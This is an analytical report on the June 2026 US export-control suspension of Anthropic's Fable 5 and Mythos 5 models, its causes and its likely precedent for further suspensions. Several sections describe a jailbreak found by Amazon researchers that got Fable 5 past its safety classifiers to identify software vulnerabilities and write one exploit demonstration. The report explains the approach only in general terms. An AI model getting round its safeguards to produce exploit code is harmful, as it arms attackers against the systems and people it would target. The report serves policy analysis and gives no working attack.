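# Government suspensions of frontier AI models: whether one leads to more, and what a pattern would mean for the industry

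## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the San Francisco AI company Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The department lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days later. The order was an export control, a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. The US government had never before used one to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

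The suspension raises the questions of whether governments will withdraw more AI systems and how repeated withdrawals would affect the industry. Anyone who builds on a model or buys access to one now knows that it can become unavailable within an afternoon. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it was suspended. The suspension also matters to investors. Anthropic's May funding round had valued it at $965 billion, and it had filed papers for a share listing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, thought the threat of another shutdown could obstruct that listing. Some observers expect the June order to lead to more, some attribute it to bad relations between one company and one administration, and some think officials will prefer to act before a model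 is released.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable available at the time. In this report, a withdrawal is any government act that makes a released AI system unavailable to some or all of its users. A suspension is a withdrawal that is temporary or that the government can lift once the company meets certain conditions. The June order was a suspension. Governments can also order or request a pre-release restriction, which delays a model or limits who gets it at release. Also in June, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, gave its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

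The June order set no legal precedent, meaning a court ruling that binds or guides later courts, because it ended in a negotiated settlement. It may still have set a practical precedent by making similar government acts easier or more expected, without binding anyone. Four members of Congress seem to have had the practical kind in mind when they wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they warned of consequences for developers and investors well beyond Anthropic.

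### Release, report and order

Anthropic had introduced an earlier version of Mythos in April. The model could find unknown flaws in software and chain them into working attacks, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more, so they could repair their own systems first.

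On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public with blocks on certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an older model, Opus 4.8, answered requests that touched on these subjects. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5.

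Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. For instance, a request to find security flaws in a program might come from a defender or an attacker, and the classifiers would block it either way. The company called this a safety margin.

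A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a wide range. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected narrow ones to turn up.

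Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic, found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Officials urged Jassy to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that the cyber abilities of every frontier model, including those of other companies, were a worry. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

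Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that a caller gave the company 90 minutes, starting at 1 pm Washington time, to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that the caller did not explain. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

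The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, uses these letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a stated export, with immediate effect and no public rulemaking. Lawyers disagree about whether this power covers AI models. This letter covered any export, re-export or transfer of the two models to any foreign person worldwide, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times.

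The order as written left Americans free to use both models, but they lost access too because of the "deemed export" doctrine. Under US law, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner on American soil has exported it to that person's home country, so letting a French student in Boston on a visa use Fable 5 would have counted as an export to France. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers, and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and the order applied at once, so the safe way to comply was to shut out everyone. Its other models stayed available.

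### The return of the models

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that on Sunday 14 June more than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had stalled by Tuesday.

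When talks resumed, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept his distance. People familiar with the talks said this change reduced friction, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Mythos 5 could go back to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Everyone else still needed a licence, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Lutnick also kept the right to alter the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

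On Tuesday 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited for the time being to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic continued negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. Some foreign users of Mythos 5 therefore still had no access after the controls ended.

### The disputed jailbreak

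The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous the Amazon bypass was, and about what Anthropic did when officials raised it.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or take the model down. By Sacks's account, Amodei refused, saying the jailbreak was not a serious risk, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks described the jailbreak as giving access to a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a report favourable to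 the administration, went further and stated that the jailbreak had given access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its statement of 12 June. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. According to the company, this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, no frontier developer could release anything new.

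Eighteen days later the company backed the claim with tests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. For the single piece of exploit code, every model Anthropic tried produced the same demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7. Haiku's success is striking because it is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. In Anthropic's terms, the bypass reached only the safety margin, which consists of probably harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks as a precaution.

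These results come from a party to the dispute and should be read with care. Anthropic wrote that "many" models found the vulnerabilities and that "every" model wrote the exploit, so some of the weaker models may have failed to find the vulnerabilities. Its 12 June statement mentions only the discovery of flaws, not the exploit code. The test also covered only what Amazon's prompts produced, so it cannot show what a determined attacker might have achieved with the same technique.

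Most outside opinion on record supports Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's reaction looked far out of proportion to its contents. The researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask AI models every day. Moussouris got the report from Anthropic and campaigned to have the controls lifted, so she was not a neutral reviewer, though she was outside the company. Other specialists told CyberScoop that nobody had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach the dangerous new abilities that worried officials. The administration has published no test showing otherwise.

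Even if Anthropic is right about the bypass, the order may still have had a basis, because the two sides were applying different standards. Anthropic's comparison with Haiku and Kimi relies on an incremental-risk test, under which a government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Officials seem to have applied something closer to a capability test, under which a government restricts a model because it has a sensitive ability, whatever other models can do. One of them told Axios that rival models were not a national security threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Under a capability test, a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same hole in a weaker model's, because Fable 5's safeguards guard more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic would reply that the hole came nowhere near exposing those capabilities.

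The argument about Anthropic's conduct is harder to resolve because it depends on what was said in private phone calls. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's opening position was that there was no real issue and it would do nothing (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Both sides agree that Amodei played down the finding and did not take the models offline when officials asked. Anthropic announced its repair only on 30 June, and nothing suggests that it could have had one ready in 90 minutes, so the demand that Friday afternoon to "fix or pull" was probably in practice a demand to take the models offline.

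Accounts of the launch also differ. The person close to Anthropic quoted by iTnews said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, while Axios' source said only that officials knew of the plan and did not object. An administration official rejected this as a defence, saying that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic acknowledges this but maintains that the same is true of every model on the market.

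At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the order came from the government's own evaluation of the risk, not from a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate. But only Anthropic has reported this verdict, and CAISI may not be free to confirm or correct it. Officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

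### The claim of Chinese access

On 13 June, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) gave a different explanation for the order. Citing one unnamed person, it reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it had gained access, or how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that officials had never mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls, and that the company bars use of its products from within China.

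Later reports suggest something less dramatic than an intrusion. Semafor, which had published the claim, wrote on 26 June that the worry was about Glasswing partners too closely linked to China, and reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications company. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls some weeks before the June order, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off a global telecoms firm promptly when asked, without any such threat. Several news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

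If this is the origin of the suspicion, it concerns who was on Anthropic's list of partners for Mythos, not Fable 5's safeguards. It could explain why the order covered both models when the Amazon report was about Fable 5 alone, but the evidence is too thin to say more.

### The terms of the lifting

Lutnick's letter of 30 June said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The letter, which Reuters saw, also said the department could reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman).

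The company published its own, longer version on the same day. Part of it was technical. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, at the price of more false alarms in ordinary coding work. The rest consisted of four undertakings to the government:

- Designated officials get early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test both the model and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff on hand.
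- Anthropic investigates significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notifies the government. It hands over new safeguards for independent testing, and its reports on threats before it publishes them.
- It sets up dedicated teams for joint security research and gives the government a "significant" amount of computing power for the purpose.
- It works with the government and with other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

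Anthropic presented these commitments as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation and of the voluntary review of new models that President Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June. But Lutnick tied the end of the controls to the commitments and threatened to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke them. For Anthropic, then, the commitments are not fully voluntary and work much like licence conditions. They also cover models that did not yet exist.

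Alongside the undertakings, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. The first criterion incorporates Anthropic's position in the June dispute, because a jailbreak scores low on it whenever weaker models can already do the same. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would have scored very low on this criterion. The published parts of Lutnick's letters do not show that the government has accepted this way of measuring severity.

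### Undisclosed facts

The government did not publish its order of 12 June, its reason for the order or the legal basis, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The public knows about the letter's contents only from Anthropic and from reporters who saw copies, and their descriptions differ. Bloomberg reported that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported that it contained a warning about the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, which might use the models directly or get them through someone else. Anthropic said that it gave no specific details of the concern. The three descriptions are compatible if Lutnick named a category of risk but gave no facts to show that these two models posed it.

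The evaluation Kessler referred to is also missing. The four members of Congress had asked for it in June, among twelve questions covering much of what outsiders could not know. They also asked whether the ability that worried the department was unique to Anthropic's models, whether the department had measured other companies' models against the same standard, and whether any other developer had received a similar letter. Kessler answered one procedural question in testimony a month later, saying that other departments had not conducted a review because the rules did not require one.

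Amazon's role is only partly clear. The company declines to discuss its advice to governments. An unnamed source told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, which is hard to reconcile with the account of a chance remark on an unrelated call. At least five other companies also called Washington, but they have not been named.

No one has explained why the government changed its mind. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards but described neither, and Axios could not establish how Anthropic had met the concerns. The improved classifier is the obvious possible explanation, but it stops only one technique, and Anthropic itself says that others will follow. Lutnick has not said how serious a new technique would have to be for the department to reimpose the controls.

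## The case that one suspension makes more of them likely

Governments can make AI policy by publishing a draft rule for comment or by acting case by case. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argued that officials often start case by case with a new technology because events move faster than rulemaking. Each enforcement decision becomes a precedent, and in time the precedents "begin to function like a rule" even though nobody wrote one. Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, wrote this three days after the June order and did not think the pattern was unique to the Trump administration.

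Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* went further, arguing that developers already need the government's permission to release a frontier model. On this reading, officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone, and chose an order about foreigners knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. If officials can do that to any model they judge too dangerous, developers are working under a licensing regime without formal tests or agreed thresholds. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, thought a tool this flexible was "bound to be used again", whoever is president.

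Anthropic warns that the June standard would halt new releases across the industry. It says that every safeguard now in use is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, and that perfect resistance does not appear possible for any developer. A government that recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak would therefore recall them all. This shows how far the standard could reach, but not that officials will apply it to anyone else. Hoefer's argument also has a gap, because it concerns a series of decisions and the June order is only one.

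### Slippery slopes and ratchets

Volokh's (2003) law article *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. A sound distinction between A and B helps only if the people who decide later care about it.

Sometimes one decision makes a later one more likely by making it cheaper. Volokh, a law professor, imagined a plan to put police cameras on street lamps. Suppose that 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent storage, and 60% want cameras with both. Suppose also that 30% of the voters in each of the last two groups would vote no because of the price. A direct vote on cameras with face recognition gets 42% and fails. A vote on plain cameras gets 56% and passes. Once the city has paid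 for the cameras, those voters no longer object to the price, and face recognition passes with 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

For AI suspensions to follow this path, some officials must have wanted to suspend models but held back because of the drawbacks, and the June order must have reduced those drawbacks. Volokh wrote about voters, legislators and judges, and said he had not focused closely on executive decisions. The June order was an executive decision made by a handful of people, so a change in how they see the drawbacks could have a large effect, and replacing them could undo that effect.

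In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a related process that took place over decades. He argued that the US government's power over the economy grew like a ratchet in the 20th century. It expanded suddenly in each war or depression and shrank afterwards, but not to the level it would have reached without the crisis. In 1917, for instance, Congress gave the president wartime control over dealings in gold and foreign exchange through the Trading with the Enemy Act. Franklin Roosevelt used the same act in March 1933, in peacetime, to close the banks.

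Higgs thought such powers survive partly because officials and beneficiaries defend them, and partly because people who have lived through an emergency measure without disaster learn to tolerate it. He also argued that governments in a crisis like to give commands instead of spending money, because private parties bear the cost of a command and it never appears in a tax bill. An export-control letter fits that description well, since Anthropic and its customers bore the cost of the 18-day outage and Congress did not have to approve any spending.

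A suspension acts as a ratchet only if the oversight it leaves behind lasts and goes beyond what would have happened anyway. The June suspension left Anthropic's commitments on future models and Lutnick's stated right to bring the controls back. But President Trump had set up the voluntary review of new models ten days before the order, so some of this oversight was already coming.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar objection to Higgs's account of wars and depressions, quoted in Econlib (2014). Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Applied to AI, the objection would be that governments seek control of frontier models because of what the models can do. There might then be many more suspensions, but the June order would not have caused them.

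### The standard that officials carry over

How many suspensions follow depends heavily on which test officials adopt. A capability test restricts a model for having a sensitive ability, while an incremental-risk test restricts it only for adding to what adversaries can already do. Hoefer, who drew this distinction, thought there were serious arguments for both. Restricting an ability that is available everywhere burdens American companies and their allies and denies a determined adversary very little. But nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may act too late.

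Anthropic named eight other models that wrote the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5 in its tests. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, could presumably write it too, for a rough count of ten models including Fable 5. How many of them officials would restrict depends on where they set the threshold and whether they judge the reported behaviour or everything the model can do.

| Test | Question officials would ask | Models reached |
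|---|---|---|
| Capability, low bar | Can the model write this exploit demonstration? | 10 (Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the eight others) |
| Capability, high bar | Does the underlying model have cyber abilities at the level of Mythos? | 2 (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) |
| Incremental risk, reported behaviour | Did the jailbreak give an attacker anything new? | 0 |
| Incremental risk, all abilities | Does the model give users cyber abilities they cannot get elsewhere? | 1 (Mythos 5), or 2 if Fable 5's safeguards fail broadly |

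Ten is a minimum, since models Anthropic did not test might also succeed. One of the eight, the Chinese Kimi K2.7, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, and the Commerce Department could not withdraw it by sending a letter. The incremental-risk argument applies here because, under the low bar, the department could take nine models away from ordinary users while attackers kept one that does the same job.

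The June order fits the high bar because, as far as anyone outside the government knows, the department left the other eight models alone. Anthropic's warning about an industry-wide halt assumes something close to the low bar, and the government's conduct in June is evidence against that assumption.

The high bar could still produce a growing number of suspensions. Anthropic expects developers to release more models with powerful cyber abilities in the coming months. Each model that reached Mythos's level would meet the capability test. Under the incremental-risk test, the number of suspensions would eventually fall, because once such abilities were widely available, suspending one more model would not keep attackers from getting them.

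Hoefer thought agencies would tend to favour the capability test because it is easier to administer. An agency needs only the model and a list of abilities it considers sensitive. CAISI already evaluates frontier models before release and has examined what they can do without their safeguards. To apply the incremental-risk test, an agency must also know what adversaries can do with every other model and tool, and update the comparison as new ones appear.

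The incremental-risk test is also slowest when the model really is dangerous, because showing that a model adds risk means ruling out all the alternatives. It can clear a harmless finding within hours, since one counterexample is enough to show that the finding is nothing new. Anthropic had one, GPT-5.5, by the evening of the order. An official worried about irreversible harm therefore has an understandable reason to skip the test.

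Volokh described a similar pressure on courts, which can replace a rule that requires a lot of fact-finding with a simpler one. But the simpler rule may be laxer. In his example, the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the justices found the obscenity test hard to apply. Officials who tired of comparing models might similarly give up on restricting them. They might also get help from developers, who would do much of the comparison under the severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies. Officials would then have to decide how far to trust the scores.

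### Why the next order might be easier

Officials now have a suspension letter that worked, and BIS has experience issuing it, adjusting it to let selected organisations back in, and withdrawing it. Volokh lists experience among the things that make a later decision easier, because people worry less about a measure once the government has fixed its early mistakes.

Officials could also reuse their reason for the suspension. Transformer quotes an Axios report in which an official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems. The next large jump in cyber ability could justify another few weeks on the same grounds.

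Drafting did little to delay the June order, however, since the letter went out a day after Amazon raised the alarm. A template that saves a day's work does not make suspensions much more likely. The government may even be more cautious now, because the order also affected American users and some of Anthropic's own engineers. The June experience will probably affect how the next order is worded more than whether there is one.

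Better information could matter more. Anthropic has promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and has invited outside researchers to submit potential ones through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Volokh's example of this mechanism is gun registration, which lets the police know which houses to search even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of confiscation. A steady supply of jailbreak reports would likewise give officials more occasions to act. But it might also make each report less alarming, especially if the report came with the company's analysis and a fix.

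A second suspension may also be politically easier than the first. Volokh argued that people often treat the existence of a law as evidence that the law is sensible. He thought they were most likely to do this when the subject is complex, they have no strong views on it, and they trust the institution that made the decision. AI-assisted hacking is complex, and most voters have probably never formed a view on suspending models.

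The lesson people draw from a precedent also depends on why they think the decision was made. Volokh gives the example of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Some people will conclude that the police may photograph lawbreakers, and others that the police may record everyone in public. The Commerce Department never published its reasons for the June order, so a later official could cite it as a narrow response to one jailbreak or as proof that the government may suspend any model with strong cyber abilities.

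The condition of trust is the weak point in this argument. Because the administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials had acted for safety or to crush a company they disliked. People who suspect the second motive will not take the order as evidence that suspensions are wise. The order also produced organised opponents among security specialists and in Congress. Volokh allowed for such a reaction, noting that one decision can make a later one less likely and that public awareness of a slippery slope can help stop the slide. The public reaction may therefore have made another suspension politically riskier, but officials themselves probably see less risk, since the order ended with new commitments from Anthropic and no defeat in court.

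### Why officials might get their way without an order

Those commitments are the best reason for officials to threaten a suspension again, but if the threat works, they won't need to order one. An outage is expensive for a developer and embarrassing for a government that wants American AI to succeed. If both sides expect a dispute to end with a new safeguard and some promises, they can avoid the outage by agreeing to those terms at the start.

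Something similar may have happened before June. In the dispute over a foreign partner's access to Mythos, officials got what they wanted without issuing an order, whether or not they threatened one.

Customers may not have fewer outages even if governments and developers bargain more. With the June suspension in mind, a developer may take a model down after a phone call from officials, and its users would lose access as they would under an export control. Interruptions could then increase without a second formal order. They would also be harder to count, because neither side would have to explain them.

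Bargaining can also fail, as it did on 12 June, when the two sides could not agree how serious the bypass was. Such disagreements can recur even when both sides know the likely outcome well. Volokh also describes an "enforcement need", in which people who would never have voted for a rule may support harsh enforcement once it exists because they dislike seeing anyone flout it. An official who thought the June order excessive might still vote to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises. The first suspension would then have directly caused a second, but this would threaten Anthropic and not companies that have made no such promises.

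Restrictions on Anthropic could spread to its rivals if there is pressure to treat all the companies equally. Volokh illustrates this with school vouchers. If a state pays for private schools but excludes religious ones, some voters who opposed vouchers will vote to include religious schools, because they dislike unequal treatment even more than they dislike vouchers. Similarly, a legislator who would have preferred no suspensions might rather suspend every comparable model than single out one company. Anthropic itself wants the government to apply the same rules to all frontier developers.

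Officials could also treat companies equally by restricting none of them, and Lutnick moved in that direction when he lifted the controls on Anthropic. They may also see the companies differently. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the model had led to the controls. If Anthropic's conduct was the reason, a rival with an equally capable model could avoid an order by cooperating. OpenAI seems to have done so when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, a request that DW also reported. So far, the pressure for equal treatment has led to that request but not to a second suspension.

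Few other governments could copy the June order. The Commerce Department could cut off users around the world because Anthropic is an American company, while a foreign regulator can usually block a service only in its own country. Some regulators also needed no American example to act. Italy's privacy authority had already acted against AI services more than once. R Street expected other countries to respond to the order by developing their own AI or looking for partners outside the United States. That would protect them from the next American order, but any government that succeeded in developing its own AI would also have a domestic developer whose models it could order offline.

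## The case that the suspension was an exception

If officials issued the June order mainly because the developer was Anthropic, it is weak evidence that more suspensions will follow. The company had been in open conflict with the Trump administration since February and was suing it in two courts. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote three days after the order that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. He added that both sides wanted to settle quickly, in the government's case because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days. If the order also hurt the government politically, officials have even less reason to suspend other companies' models.

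The order also went against the administration's general policy. As R Street noted, Trump had just scrapped a plan for a 90-day government review of new models after industry leaders objected. The executive order he signed instead allowed a 30-day review and ruled out mandatory licensing. BIS was also using restrictions sparingly at the time. By July it had added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures reported by S&P Global.

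### The quarrel over military use of Claude

The fullest account of the earlier conflict is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon seemed content with these terms. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

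That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

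Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, citing a law that Congress passed in 2010 to stop adversaries from sabotaging national security systems. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

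Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's whole rationale was Michael's four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Thayer disagreed with the ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank. He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates in operations when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

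The government has done better in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, where Anthropic challenged Hegseth's decision to exclude Claude under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. At a hearing in May, less than a month before the export-control order, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The same two judges ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

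Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won its challenge to the designation under the 2010 law and lost its challenge to the one under the 2018 law.

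### How far the quarrel explains the June order

Hegseth welcomed the order, but that does not show that he had a part in the decision. The day after it, he wrote on X that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever", and that "Every passing day proves why that was the right move" (The Hill, *Hegseth, White House allies intensify attacks on Anthropic*, 2026). *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) names only officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department on the calls with Amodei, and the rules did not require the Defense Department to approve the letter. Some of these officials had also taken sides against Anthropic, however. Bessent, for example, who pressed Amodei to withdraw Fable 5, had announced in March that the Treasury was dropping all Anthropic products.

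Relations had also improved by June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the White House described an April meeting with Amodei as "productive and constructive". Around the same time, news reports cited in the district court's order said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos. The government would have been unlikely to adopt Anthropic's most sensitive product if it were trying to destroy the company.

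The warning came from Amazon, which had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and no obvious wish to see it punished. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Both statements come from the administration, which had an obvious interest in giving a security reason for the suspension.

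The evidence best fits a mixture of the two causes. Amazon's report gave officials a security concern, and bad relations made them less willing to accept Anthropic's reassurances. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company and the officials seemed to "speak in different languages". Officials also said they could not reach Amodei on the Friday because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request. Officials might have accepted a promise to fix the flaw if it had come from a developer they trusted.

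The best evidence that officials singled out Anthropic is that the Commerce Department did not restrict OpenAI's Daybreak model, which, as CyberScoop noted, could also find and repair software vulnerabilities. That may have been for other reasons, since officials said that rival models were less capable than Mythos, and nobody is known to have reported a bypass in Daybreak to the White House. On 13 June an official said the White House had no plan to extend the controls to other companies, according to a report in The Information that Digital Today relayed. But within two weeks officials were concerned enough about GPT-5.6 to ask OpenAI to limit its release, though they issued a formal order only to Anthropic.

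### The political cost

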